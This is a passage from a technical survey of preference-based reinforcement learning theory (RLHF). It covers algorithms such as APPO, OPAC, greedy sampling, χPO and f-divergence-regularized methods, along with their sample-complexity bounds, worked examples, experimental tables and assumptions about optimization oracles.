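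m(π̄; r) = average of m(π_t; r) ≥ average of m(π_t; r_t) ≥ average of m(π; r_t) − ρ ≥ min over r′ of m(π; r′) − ρ.

The first inequality holds because r_t is the worst reward function for π_t, and the second is the regret bound. The third holds because the target's margin under any r_t is at least its worst-case margin. The mixture's guaranteed margin is therefore within ρ of the best any policy can achieve. Unlike the argument for a single fit, this one does not require a convex class of reward functions, but it does require the oracle to find the true worst case in every round.

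The policy updates have to be small. Suppose a learner in the three-response example switched every round to the best response under the latest worst-case rewards. When it always picks B, the worst-case rewards are 0.42 for B and 1.10 for C, so it switches to C. When it always picks C, they are 0.85 for B and −1.0 for C, so it switches back. The learner alternates forever, and its average policy, which picks B and C equally often, guarantees a margin of only −0.10.

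With small multiplicative steps, probability moves from C to B when the worst-case rewards rank B higher, and back when they rank C higher. The policy settles at the max-min solution, where the two worst-case rewards are equal. There, the learner picks C about 5% of the time and guarantees a margin of 0.44.

To bound the regret, consider a single state with |A| actions and values between 0 and R. The KL divergence from the target policy to the current policy starts at no more than log|A|, because π₁ is uniform, and it can never fall below zero. If the current policy earns g less than the target under f_t, the update reduces this divergence by at least ηg − η²R²/2. The total shortfall over T rounds is therefore at most

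log|A|/η + ηR²T/2.

With η proportional to √( log|A| / (R²T) ), the average shortfall is of order R · √( log|A| / T ).

In a task with H steps, the target's total advantage over the current policy is the sum of its advantages in the states that the target visits. The distribution of these states doesn't change between rounds, so the one-state bound applies to each state, and the average regret is of order RH · √( log|A| / T ). Kang and Oh prove this for any sequence of value functions, including one chosen adversarially.

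The hard part of PSPI is the oracle call in step 2. Xie and colleagues show that if the value functions are linear in known features, replacing the threshold with a penalty turns this step into a convex quadratic program that standard solvers handle efficiently. For general classes of value functions, estimating a violation of the Bellman equation requires a second fit inside the first, so even the penalized version is a min-max problem. PSPI also needs a numerical reward at every step, which human comparisons don't provide.

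### A fixed penalty around the ordinary fit

Kang and Oh adapt the game to comparisons in an algorithm called APPO (Adversarial Preference-based Policy Optimization). The learner has N labeled comparisons and U unlabeled pairs of trajectories, all from the same data-collecting policy μ. It first computes the ordinary likelihood fit r̂ and never returns to the labels. In each round, it then looks for a reward function that minimizes

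m(π_t; r) + λ · E(r), with E(r) = E_μ[ | Δ_r(τ, τ′) − Δ_r̂(τ, τ′) | ],

where m is the margin over μ and Δ_r(τ, τ′) is the reward difference between two trajectories, as in FREEHAND's guarantee. The penalty E(r) measures how far r departs from the fit on typical pairs, and estimating it takes only unlabeled trajectories.

A more obvious penalty would be the fall in average log-likelihood, which resembles the Lagrangian form of FREEHAND's constraint. Kang and Oh reject it because their game has no multiplier to set its weight, so it does not guarantee statistical efficiency. Near the best fit, an error of size e in the rewards adds a penalty proportional to e² but can lower the policy's margin by an amount proportional to e. With a fixed weight, some departure from r̂ therefore always lowers the margin by more than it adds in penalty, and the size of that departure does not shrink as data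 accumulate. A weight that grows as √N would fix this, as it does for the modified fits in the previous section. The absolute difference grows in proportion to e, so a fixed λ is enough.

Let C_π be the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under π and its probability under μ. Changing the rewards can lower the margin of π by at most C_π · E(r). If λ is at least C_π, no change lowers the objective, so r̂ is a worst-case reward function. APPO therefore need not change the fitted rewards for well-covered policies, and becomes pessimistic only about policies that produce some trajectories much more often than μ does.

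In the three-response example, 104 of the 208 compared responses are A, 100 are B and 4 are C. If we treat these shares as μ, about 3.8% of random pairs contain exactly one C. Lowering C's reward by e then adds a penalty of 0.038λe and reduces the policy's margin by (p − 0.019)e, where p is the probability of C under the policy. With λ = 3, the reduction exceeds the penalty only if p is above about 13%. Below that level, the policy is updated on the fitted rewards and moves toward C. Above it, C's reward drops to the lowest value the class allows and the policy moves away from C, so p fluctuates around 13%.

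This threshold depends on how common C is in the data but not on the total amount of data. With a hundred times as many comparisons in the same proportions, FREEHAND would choose C outright, because C's lowest reward in the confidence set (0.87) would exceed B's fitted reward. APPO with λ = 3 would still choose C only about 13% of the time. It would need a λ of about 26 or more to let the policy choose C every time, and its error bound grows in proportion to λ. (The condition λ ≥ C_π, which is sufficient but not always necessary, would require a λ of at least 52.) Setting λ therefore means deciding in advance how poorly covered a target to compete with, a decision FREEHAND does not require.

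### Searching over value functions instead of rewards

Computing m(π_t; r) seems to require trajectories from π_t, which a fixed dataset does not contain. Kang and Oh first analyze APPO-rollout, a version for learners that know the environment or can act in it without asking for more labels. In each round, it runs the current policy, finds the unfavorable reward function, and fits the policy's value function to further runs by least squares. It suits text generation, where running the policy means sampling responses.

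The main version of APPO needs no new trajectories. It relies on an identity known as the performance difference lemma:

m(π; r) = Σ_h E_μ[ Q_h(s_h, π) − Q_h(s_h, a_h) ].

Here Q is the action-value function of π under r, and Q_h(s, π) is its average over π's actions in state s. The right-hand side uses only states and actions from the data. As in Feng and Fu's method, any value function f implies a reward function r_f, which is f(s, a) minus the expected value of the next state, so the learner can search over value functions directly.

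1. Fit r̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, and fit a model of the environment's transitions to the unlabeled trajectories in the same way.
2. In round t, find the f_t that minimizes Σ_h average[ f_h(s_h, π_t) − f_h(s_h, a_h) ] + λ · E(r_f), where the average and the penalty use the recorded trajectories and r_f uses the fitted transition model.
3. Set π_{t+1}(a | s) ∝ π_t(a | s) · exp( η · f_t(s, a) ).
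4. After T rounds, return the uniform mixture of all the policies.

The first term in step 2 lowers the values of the actions that the current policy would choose, relative to the recorded actions. The penalty keeps the implied rewards close to the likelihood fit. Since f_t is already a value function, the learner can use it in step 3 without evaluating the policy separately.

### What the guarantee requires

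The theorem for APPO assumes realizability for both the reward class ℛ and the transition class 𝒫. Total rewards must lie between 0 and R. The value class ℱ must contain the value function of every policy under every candidate reward function, which is a demanding condition for a class of fixed size. Finally, λ must exceed C, the largest trajectory-level ratio between the optimal policy and μ, but only by a constant factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss relative to the optimal policy is then at most a constant times

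C · κ · √( H · log(|ℛ|/δ) / N ) + RH · √( max{ HT · log(H|ℱ|/δ), log(H|𝒫|/δ) } / U ) + RH · √( log|A| / T ).

The three terms come from errors in the likelihood fit, errors from limited unlabeled data, and the regret of the policy updates. To see how they arise, we ignore the unlabeled-data error and write r_t for the reward function implied by f_t. For the optimal policy π⋆, four inequalities hold in each round.

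- m(π⋆; r⋆) ≤ m(π⋆; r̂) + (error of the likelihood fit).
- m(π⋆; r̂) ≤ m(π⋆; r_t) + λE(r_t), because λ exceeds C.
- m(π⋆; r_t) = m(π_t; r_t) + (regret in round t).
- m(π_t; r_t) + λE(r_t) ≤ m(π_t; r⋆) + λE(r⋆), because r_t minimizes the penalized margin.

When we add these up, λE(r_t) cancels. The loss of π_t is therefore at most the sum of the fit's error, the regret and λE(r⋆). The last term is small because the likelihood fit predicts reward differences well on typical pairs. Because λE(r_t) cancels, APPO never has to determine whether r_t is plausible, so it doesn't need a confidence set.

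To come within ε of the optimal policy, APPO needs a number of rounds of order

T = R²H² · log|A| / ε².

The number of labeled comparisons is of order C²κ²H · log(|ℛ|/δ)/ε². Kang and Oh describe this as matching FREEHAND, and it does in its dependence on ε, κ and the size of the reward class. Its dependence on coverage is worse, because FREEHAND's requirement grows with C_r², which is at most C, while APPO's grows with C². If C = 26 and C_r² = C, APPO's bound requires 26 times as many labels.

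The larger drawback is the amount of unlabeled data required. The number of unlabeled trajectories grows as 1/ε² for the version of FREEHAND for unknown dynamics, but as R⁴H⁵/ε⁴ for APPO. Each policy in the game depends on all the earlier value functions, so there are up to |ℱ|^T possible policies, and the data must give accurate estimates for all of them. More rounds reduce the regret but increase the number of possible policies. Halving ε takes four times as many rounds and labels and sixteen times as many unlabeled trajectories. APPO-rollout needs only on the order of 1/ε² recorded unlabeled trajectories, but it also collects on the order of 1/ε² new ones in every round, so the total number of new trajectories also grows as 1/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors.

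### Results on robot tasks

Kang and Oh tested APPO on Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The data came from the training histories of agents that succeeded about half the time. A program rather than people labeled pairs of 25-step segments according to the true reward, and it recorded a tie when the difference was small. The main baseline, MR, fits an ordinary reward model and runs implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm, on its rewards. APPO used the same reward model. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

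| Task | MR, 500 labels | APPO, 500 labels | MR, 1,000 labels | APPO, 1,000 labels | Implicit Q-learning with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 10.1 | 53.5 | 8.5 | 59.0 | 88.3 |
| Button press with wall | 0.3 | 64.3 | 0.5 | 63.0 | 56.3 |
| Dial turn | 61.4 | 81.0 | 69.4 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| Box close | 29.1 | 18.2 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 93.4 |
| Drawer open | 98.0 | 87.7 | 98.4 | 98.6 | 100.0 |
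| Lever pull | 79.3 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 77.0 | 98.5 |
| Sweep | 87.0 | 26.8 | 87.5 | 17.4 | 98.3 |
| Sweep into | 28.4 | 24.1 | 26.0 | 18.2 | 78.8 |

Among five methods, APPO had the best average rank, at 2.125, and MR came second at 2.316. APPO beat MR in 8 of the 16 settings. Its average success rate was 55%, compared with 50% for MR, but this lead comes entirely from the two button tasks, where MR almost always fails. On the other six tasks, MR averaged 65% and APPO 53%. APPO trailed MR most on the sweep task, where it did worse with 1,000 labels than with 500.

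The comparison also does not isolate the effect of pessimism, because MR and APPO use different reinforcement learning algorithms. On the dial task and the button task with a wall, APPO beat implicit Q-learning with the true rewards. Better handling of uncertain preferences cannot explain that result, since the true rewards leave no such uncertainty. The more relevant test varied λ while keeping the rest of APPO fixed. APPO learned successfully over a wide range of values, and tuning λ improved its performance and stability. In a smaller experiment on datasets that included expert demonstrations, APPO again did better than MR on the dial task, with success rates of 32% versus 16% with 500 labels and 39% versus 26% with 1,000.

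### How far the computation is solved

Kang and Oh call APPO the first offline preference-based algorithm that is both statistically and computationally efficient. APPO improves on FREEHAND by minimizing an unconstrained loss instead of searching over a constrained set. If the value functions are linear in known features, this loss is convex in the parameters, because its first term is linear and its penalty averages absolute values of linear functions. A standard solver can then find the global minimum in every round.

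Kang and Oh acknowledge that the problem is not convex for neural networks, but argue that gradient methods handle it well in practice. This is the usual argument for treating network training as an oracle. But the oracle here has to solve a modified fit, and the guarantee depends on how well it does so, because the fourth inequality above holds only if f_t scores at least as well as the true value function of π_t. A learner that stops at a poor local minimum gets rewards that are too favorable to the current policy, and the policy can exploit them. As with MEX, the learner cannot check for this.

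The version used in the experiments also differs from the analyzed algorithm in several ways.

- It takes one gradient step on the value networks and one on the policy at a time, instead of solving each fit.
- It replaces the expected value of the next state with the value of the recorded next state, which is exact only if the environment is deterministic.
- It trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates as a target, which adds a separate form of pessimism.
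- It sets the balance between the margin and the penalty to the same value for every task, without reference to the coverage ratio.
- It evaluates the current policy near the end of training instead of a mixture of all the policies.

The last change matters because the regret bound applies only to the average, and the current policy may still be cycling. Returning the mixture would require a lot of storage for a language model, because the learner would have to keep every version of the model or enough information to reconstruct it. The experiments therefore show that alternating updates can work on robot tasks, but they do not test the guarantee.

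### Step-level and trajectory-level coverage

APPO's guarantee depends on trajectory-level coverage, so it suffers from the curse of horizon. Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that a weaker condition can be enough. They measure coverage by C_sa, the largest ratio of the target policy's probability of reaching a given state and taking a given action at a given step to the data-collecting policy's probability of doing the same. In a 100-step task with only one state per step, if the target policy is 1.2 times as likely as the data-collecting policy to take its preferred action at each step, C_sa is 1.2, while the trajectory-level ratio is about 80 million.

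Their algorithm, OPAC (Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic), follows the same pattern as PSPI. In each round, it jointly chooses a value function and a reward function that minimize the current policy's estimated advantage over the data, plus weighted penalties for violating the Bellman equation and fitting the labels poorly. It then makes the same multiplicative policy update. After the last round, it returns the mixture of policies. With comparisons, the penalty for a poor fit is the ordinary preference loss. OPAC can use this loss, unlike APPO, because the weight on the loss is adjustable.

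When each trajectory has a numerical label whose expected value is its total reward, the loss after enough rounds is of order

H² · √( C_sa / n ),

up to logarithmic factors, for n trajectories and step rewards between 0 and 1. Ren and Xie prove a lower bound of order H²/√n on problems where C_sa is at most 2, so no algorithm can improve the dependence on H or n. With a reward label at every step, the known lower bound on the number of trajectories is of order H³/ε², whereas one label per trajectory requires H⁴/ε². The extra factor of H arises even in a deterministic task with one state per step and two actions. It is the cost of receiving one number in place of H separate rewards.

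The guarantee for comparisons has the same leading dependence on H, C_sa and n, with extra constant factors that depend on the comparison model. Like κ, these factors may be large because total rewards range up to H.

This is consistent with Zhan and colleagues' example of the sequences ab and ba, where comparisons provide no information despite excellent step-by-step coverage. Ren and Xie assume that a Markov policy collected the data, meaning that each action depends only on the current state. In the example, the second action always differs from the first. If the state doesn't record the first action, no Markov policy could produce such data. If it does, the data never contain a followed by a, and C_sa is infinite for a policy that takes a twice.

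A Markov policy that chose both actions at random would also produce aa and bb. One in eight comparisons would be between these two sequences, and labelers would prefer the better one about 88% of the time. The learner could then identify the correct reward function.

OPAC has a weaker coverage condition than APPO but makes a stronger assumption about the value class. It requires completeness to hold, at least approximately, for every policy and every candidate reward function, while APPO only needs the class to contain the value functions. OPAC's oracle is also harder to implement because its Bellman penalty includes a second fit inside the first to remove the effect of random transitions.

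Step-level coverage is also insufficient if the total reward is not a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds, with a label that records only overall success. They construct deterministic problems with C_sa of at most 2 in which any learner needs on the order of 2^H trajectories. With 30 steps, coming within 1/8 of the best success rate takes at least 2^28 trajectories, or about 270 million. Because the labels don't record partial success, the learner cannot accumulate evidence about separate steps.

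For text, the two kinds of coverage coincide. The state at each step is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, so reaching a given state and choosing a given last token produces one particular response. The step-level ratio at the last token is therefore the ratio for the whole response. OPAC's bound still improves on APPO's, because the number of comparisons it requires grows in proportion to this ratio instead of its square.

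## Relying on an ordinary likelihood fit and a regularized policy

A KL penalty keeps a policy random and close to its reference model. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, argue that this penalty alone protects well enough against errors in the reward model. Their learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and uses the best regularized policy for that fit, without confidence bounds, added noise, a bonus or an adversary. The guarantee scales well with the number of comparisons, but it contains a constant that grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

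### Greedy sampling

Online, each round has four steps.

1. Draw a prompt, then one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
2. Ask a person which response is better.
3. Fit a reward function r̂ to all the comparisons so far with a likelihood oracle.
4. Adopt the optimal KL-regularized policy for r̂, which is proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂/β).

With fixed data, the learner performs steps 3 and 4 once, which is the usual RLHF procedure if policy optimization reaches the exact optimum. If the learner combines the two steps using the DPO loss, the online version is XPO with its bonus weight set to zero. The method is greedy because it treats the fitted reward as correct, but its policy still samples responses at random.

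The analysis relies on a simple property of the closed-form policy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β) for every response, and so does the normalizing constant, which is an average of these values. For every reward function r and every response y,

exp(−1/β) ≤ π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp(1/β).

Every candidate for the optimal policy therefore gives positive probability to each response that the reference policy can produce, and when β is large, no candidate produces a response far more often than the reference policy does. Without the penalty, the best policy usually gives a single response, and the ratio of its probability for a response to another candidate's can be infinite.

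The penalty also makes small errors cheap. The closed form implies that any policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly

J_β(π_r⋆) − J_β(π) = β · KL( π ‖ π_r⋆ ).

The KL divergence is smooth and has its minimum where the two policies agree, so a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. In the three-response example with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, if C's true reward is 0 instead of the fitted 1.10, the fitted policy loses 0.14. If C's true reward is 0.55, the error is half as large and the loss is 0.037, about a quarter as much.

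Wu and colleagues turn this into a bound. After shifting r̂ by a constant for each prompt, which changes no policy,

loss of π_r̂ ≤ (1/β) · E_π′[ ( r̂ − r⋆ )² ],

where π′ is the optimal policy for some reward function between r̂ and r⋆. The learner does not draw responses from π′, but π′ and the current policy are each within a factor exp(1/β) of the reference policy. The error under π′ is therefore at most exp(2/β) times the error on the pairs the learner does draw. A squared width bounds that error, and the eluder dimension d limits the sum of the squared widths over all rounds. The widths appear only in the proof, so the learner never has to compute one.

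The resulting regret over T rounds is of order

exp(1/β) · d · log(𝒩T/δ),

as Wu and colleagues state it, where 𝒩 is the number of reward functions in the class. Most of the online guarantees in the previous sections grow as √T. (For linear rewards, this version of d itself grows with log T, so the total is slightly more than logarithmic.) With fixed data, coming within ε of the optimal policy takes a number of comparisons of order

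exp(2/β) · C_ref · log(𝒩/δ) / (βε).

C_ref is the largest ratio of a pair's probability when the reference policy draws both responses to its probability in the data. It equals 1 if the reference policy generated the data.

Zhao and colleagues' width penalty also gives a rate of 1/ε, and their bound depends on how well the data cover the optimal policy. That coverage may be good even when β is small. The bound for greedy sampling always includes the full factor exp(2/β), because the ratio bound must hold for the worst policy that any reward function could produce.

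The same approach works without a reward function. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, treat learning as a game between two language models, each of which tries to produce responses that people prefer to the other's and pays its own KL penalty. At the equilibrium, both models use the same policy π, which is proportional to

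π_ref(y | x) · exp( P(y beats π) / β ).

A probability of winning also lies between 0 and 1, so the ratio bound still holds. Wu and colleagues obtain logarithmic regret and a 1/ε sample size for this game, whereas Ye and colleagues had obtained 1/ε² using optimism and pessimism. But the constants are much larger. At β = 1, the constant in the online proof is about 130,000, compared with 80 for the Bradley-Terry model. The learner also needs an oracle that finds the equilibrium, which has no closed form. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues find it by repeatedly substituting the current policy into the formula, and they report that this converges.

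### The cost of a weak penalty

The factor exp(1/β) is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 485 million at β = 0.05. The constant in the proof is even larger. Its final line for the Bradley-Terry model contains (4/β) · exp(2/β + 1), which is about 5 × 10^10 at β = 0.1. Until the number of rounds exceeds this constant, the bound is weaker than the trivial bound obtained by assuming the maximum loss in every round. In the offline case, a bound of order 1/ε² without the exponential factor would be smaller for any ε above about 10^(−11).

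If rewards range from 0 to R, rather than from 0 to 1 as assumed, the factor becomes exp(R/β). This is in addition to κ, which grows exponentially with R alone. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes exponential dependence on the reward range as a flaw of all earlier online RLHF algorithms. The factor exp(R/β) arises because the optimal policy can move far from the reference policy and, unlike κ, does not depend on how people answer.

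Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling needs the exponential factor. A lower bound in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* suggests that it does. The bound concerns online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and adds no bonus. With only two possible responses and β below about 0.087, there is a reference policy for which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces loses at least 1/8 until after round

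exp( 1/(8β) ) / 2.

This is 6 rounds at β = 0.05, about 260 at β = 0.02 and about 134,000 at β = 0.01. The same conclusion holds for DPO on fixed data.

The same mechanism applies to greedy sampling, as a small example shows. Suppose an ordinary response has reward 0, an excellent one has reward 1, and the reference policy gives the excellent response with probability p. The learner considers two reward functions, the true one and one that gives both responses 0. Comparisons of the ordinary response with itself fit both functions equally well. If the likelihood fit breaks the tie in favor of the all-zero function, the greedy policy stays at the reference policy until it draws the excellent response. With two draws per round, this takes about 1/(2p) rounds on average. The table shows the loss at β = 0.1.

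| Probability p of the excellent response | Average wait in rounds | Loss per round | Total loss during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0.53 | 26 |
| 0.001 | 500 | 0.31 | 156 |
| 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0.12 | 581 |
| 0.00001 | 50,000 | 0.020 | 995 |
| 0.000001 | 500,000 | 0.0022 | 1,089 |

The wait grows as the excellent response becomes rarer, but the loss per round falls, because the KL penalty stops even the optimal policy from giving a very rare response often. The total loss levels off at about β · exp(1/β)/2, which is 1,100 here and about 12 million at β = 0.05. The loss from greedy sampling therefore does contain a factor exponential in 1/β, at least when the fit breaks ties unfavorably. An optimistic learner would break the tie the other way and, at p = 0.0001, would give the excellent response 69% of the time from the first round.

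In this example, a passive learner needs about 1/p comparisons to find the excellent response, and 1/p is also the coverage ratio for a policy that always gives it. Once 1/p exceeds exp(1/β), missing the response does little harm. The learner therefore needs on the order of min{ 1/p, exp(1/β) } comparisons, or min{ 1/p, exp(R/β) } if rewards range up to R.

Logarithmic regret and exponentially slow learning are compatible because they describe different stages. For a fixed β, the reference policy eventually produces every response that matters, and after that further errors add little regret because the loss is quadratic. A regret bound of exp(1/β) · log T still allows a constant loss in each of the early rounds. Drawing one response from the reference policy, as Wu and colleagues do, prevents some failures of online DPO, but it doesn't help when the reference policy rarely produces the good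 response.

Their simulations do not test this regime. They use linear models with five-dimensional prompts and six fixed responses, mostly at β = 1, and average the results over five runs. For the Bradley-Terry model, they compare greedy sampling with optimistic bonuses of two sizes. For general preferences, the optimistic baseline picks its second response through a small tournament, because the method of Ye and colleagues was too hard to implement. In both settings, greedy sampling converged at a similar rate to the optimistic methods, with slightly higher cumulative regret. Runs at β = 1/2 and β = 1/3 also converged. At β = 1, however, a policy gives every response at least 37% of its reference probability, so it keeps exploring even without a bonus.

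### A stronger penalty for fixed data

For fixed data, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent over-optimization. Their remedy keeps the ordinary likelihood fit and changes the penalty. They measure coverage by

C_π = E_π[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

which equals 1 plus a multiple of the χ² divergence between the two policies.

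We can see why this quantity is a suitable measure of uncertainty from two lines of algebra. Suppose r̂ has a root-mean-square error e on responses from the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its average error under π is at most √C_π · e, and

√C_π · e ≤ β · C_π + e²/(4β).

A policy's fitted reward minus β · C_π is therefore a lower bound on its true reward, except for the term e²/(4β), which is the same for every policy. Maximizing this penalized reward is a form of pessimism that needs no confidence set. With comparisons, e measures errors in reward differences, but the argument is similar. A KL penalty does not give this bound, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the ratio.

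Huang and colleagues build this penalty into DPO. Their algorithm, χPO, finds the policy in a class Π that maximizes

Σᵢ log σ( clip[ β · φ( π(winnerᵢ)/π_ref(winnerᵢ) ) − β · φ( π(loserᵢ)/π_ref(loserᵢ) ) ] ), with φ(z) = z + log z.

Ordinary DPO uses φ(z) = log z. χPO adds the term z, which comes from the χ² penalty. It keeps the logarithm, which comes from a KL penalty, because a χ² penalty alone can set some probabilities to exactly zero, and the substitution that removes the reward model then fails. The clip operation limits the implied reward difference to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward.

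With the new link function, the optimal policy gives a response at most about 1 + R/β times as often as the reference policy does, whereas the KL penalty alone allows a factor of exp(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000.

The next table applies both penalties to the three-response example, using the shares of A, B and C in the data (50%, 48% and 2%) as the reference policy. It shows the probability of C, which has the highest fitted reward but only four comparisons.

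| β | KL penalty | χPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 11% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 45% |

χPO's guarantee concerns the plain expected reward J, without any penalty. It assumes that Π contains the optimal policy under the combined penalty and that every policy in Π implies reward differences of at most V. With n comparisons between responses from the reference policy, and β tuned to the target policy, the loss relative to that target is at most of order

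V · exp(2R) · √( C_target · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

This bound depends on single-policy coverage and, unlike the guarantees for pessimistic VPO, does not require a convex class. A learner that doesn't know the target's coverage can choose β from n and the other constants alone, but the bound then contains C_target instead of its square root. Huang and colleagues show that when a reward class generates the policies, a single β achieves the better bound for every target, but they do not know how to find it from data. The bound still contains the factor exp(2R), which is about 22,000 at R = 5.

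The computation is a single likelihood fit over policies, with no bonus to maximize and no inner minimization. If χPO and DPO each use the policies generated by the same reward class, they fit the same reward function and differ only in the policy they derive from it. The guarantee assumes that the optimizer finds the best fit in Π. For neural networks this problem is non-convex, as it is for DPO, and a comparison whose implied reward difference exceeds the clipping limit contributes no gradient. Huang and colleagues also analyze a version that first fits a reward model and then optimizes a policy with the χ² penalty. This version requires a likelihood oracle and a policy-optimization oracle for the new objective.

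Their conclusion is consistent with the offline guarantee for greedy sampling because the two results measure loss differently. Wu and colleagues fix β and include the KL penalty in the objective. A learner that wants a high plain reward must let β shrink as data accumulate, since the penalty biases it away from the best policy. But the bound for greedy sampling contains exp(2/β)/n, which is small only if β stays above about 2/log n, so the bias from the penalty shrinks no faster than 1/log n.

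Huang and colleagues construct a problem where DPO fails in this way. For every choice of β, its loss falls only as 1/log n, whereas χPO's falls as 1/√n. Ignoring constants, these rates are about 0.07 and 0.001 for a million comparisons. Adding the supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO, as pessimistic VPO does, also fails on this problem.

For general preferences without a reward function, Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed under single-policy coverage alone. Wu and colleagues call their condition single-policy coverage, but the policy to be covered is the reference policy. Under the ratio bound, data that covers the reference policy also covers every candidate policy to within an exponential factor, so the two results are consistent.

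Huang and colleagues also compared χPO with DPO on a summarization dataset. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With one pass at β = 0.05, a standard setting for DPO, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates a weak penalty and long training, which severely degrade DPO's performance. Comparing them at equal β somewhat favors χPO, because its link function adds a second penalty. But DPO's best result is no better than χPO's, so the extra penalty does not appear to limit χPO's improvement much.

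### Other policy updates and other divergences

Dataset Reset Policy Optimization (DR-PO; Chang et al., 2024) also relies on a plain likelihood fit. It replaces the exact optimal policy with natural policy gradient steps, which are closely related to PSPI's multiplicative updates. It starts some of its runs from partial responses in the preference dataset to improve the policy where the data are informative. DR-PO requires less of policy optimization than step 4 of greedy sampling does, but it needs an extra coverage condition. According to *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, DR-PO is one of several methods that need more samples the worse the reference policy covers the other policies. The simplest measure of poor coverage is the largest ratio π/π_ref over the policy class, and under a KL penalty this ratio can again be exponential in 1/β.

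Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the online theory to a broad family of penalties. An f-divergence is the average of f(π/π_ref) over responses from the reference policy, for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Reverse KL, forward KL and χPO's mixture all have this form. If the derivative f′ has a suitable inverse h, the optimal policy is

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · h( ( r(x, y) − λ(x) ) / β ),

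where λ(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Their first algorithm is optimistic and has logarithmic regret without the factor exp(1/β). An optimistic reward function is at least as high as the true one, so the proof can measure the squared error under the current policy, which the learner already samples from. A proof for greedy sampling has to transfer the error from a different policy, which introduces the exponential factor. But the optimistic bonus is a width, so the learner must compute widths for a general reward class.

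The second algorithm avoids widths by changing where the learner samples. It draws responses from an exploration policy proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · h′( ( r̂(x, y) − λ(x) ) / β ).

The derivative h′ measures how much an error in the reward would change the probability of a response, so the learner collects more data where its policy is most sensitive to such errors. For the KL penalty, h is an exponential function and equals its own derivative, so the exploration policy is the current policy. For a mixture of KL and χ² with f(z) = z log z + (z − 1)², the exploration policy is proportional to π/(1 + 2π/π_ref), which gives less weight to responses that the current policy favors.

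The sensitivity can be close to zero when the fitted reward is badly wrong. In some rounds, the learner therefore draws one response from a version of the exploration policy tilted toward high fitted rewards and the other from a version tilted toward low ones. It then runs a likelihood fit that weights each comparison by its prompt. The weights offset differences in sampling between prompts and add neither optimism nor pessimism to the fit.

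For a model with d parameters, the loss after T comparisons is of order d/T. With the KL penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is at most about 4.5/β, which is 45 at β = 0.1, compared with billions in the proof for greedy sampling. However, this result is for T going to infinity. It comes from a Taylor expansion around the true parameters, so it describes a learner whose fit is already nearly correct. It does not limit how long the learner may take to find a rare good response, which is the source of the exponential factor in the two-response example.

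In simulations with ten fixed responses and a 25-dimensional linear reward, the second algorithm performed best under two penalties, and greedy sampling was competitive. The tilted policies are easy to compute with ten responses, but sampling from them directly takes a lot of computation for text, so *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* suggests adjusting the probabilities one token at a time.

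## Which oracles it is reasonable to assume

An algorithm can look efficient because its oracle solves a hard subproblem. FREEHAND would need only one call to an oracle that returned its max-min policy, but nobody knows how to build such an oracle for neural networks. We therefore have to decide which subproblems an algorithm may treat as solved before we can compare the five approaches.

### Tests from the literature

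Jiang and Xie require that practitioners can approximate an oracle reasonably well and that an efficient algorithm exists for special cases such as tabular and linear classes. Least-squares regression meets both conditions. For linear models it is ridge regression, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as convex, well understood and requiring little computation. For neural networks it is stochastic gradient descent on a non-convex loss, which works in many cases but has no worst-case guarantee.

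*On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) instead fixes a list of permitted oracles and counts the calls to them. The list contains the cost-sensitive classifier and least-squares regression from earlier sections, along with a linear-programming oracle, which returns a value function that nearly maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of its own predictions while keeping other weighted sums within given limits.

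Dann and colleagues' algorithm, VALOR, is oracle-efficient in environments whose hidden states change deterministically. With M hidden states per step, K actions and H steps, it finds a policy within ε of the best using on the order of MH²/ε classification calls and at most K times as many linear programs, up to logarithmic factors. The oracles' errors must be at most of order ε²/(MH³), which is about 10⁻⁶ for M = H = 10 and ε = 0.1.

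The linear-programming oracle is stronger than it looks, because VALOR uses it to search over a confidence set. The oracle finds the highest and lowest average value that any function consistent with VALOR's records gives a new state, and VALOR explores no further from that state if the two agree. FREEHAND's inner step has nearly the same form, with a limit on the log-likelihood in place of the linear constraints. For linear rewards both searches are convex problems, so FREEHAND's inner step meets Jiang and Xie's condition on special cases. It is unclear whether anyone can approximate that step well for neural networks.

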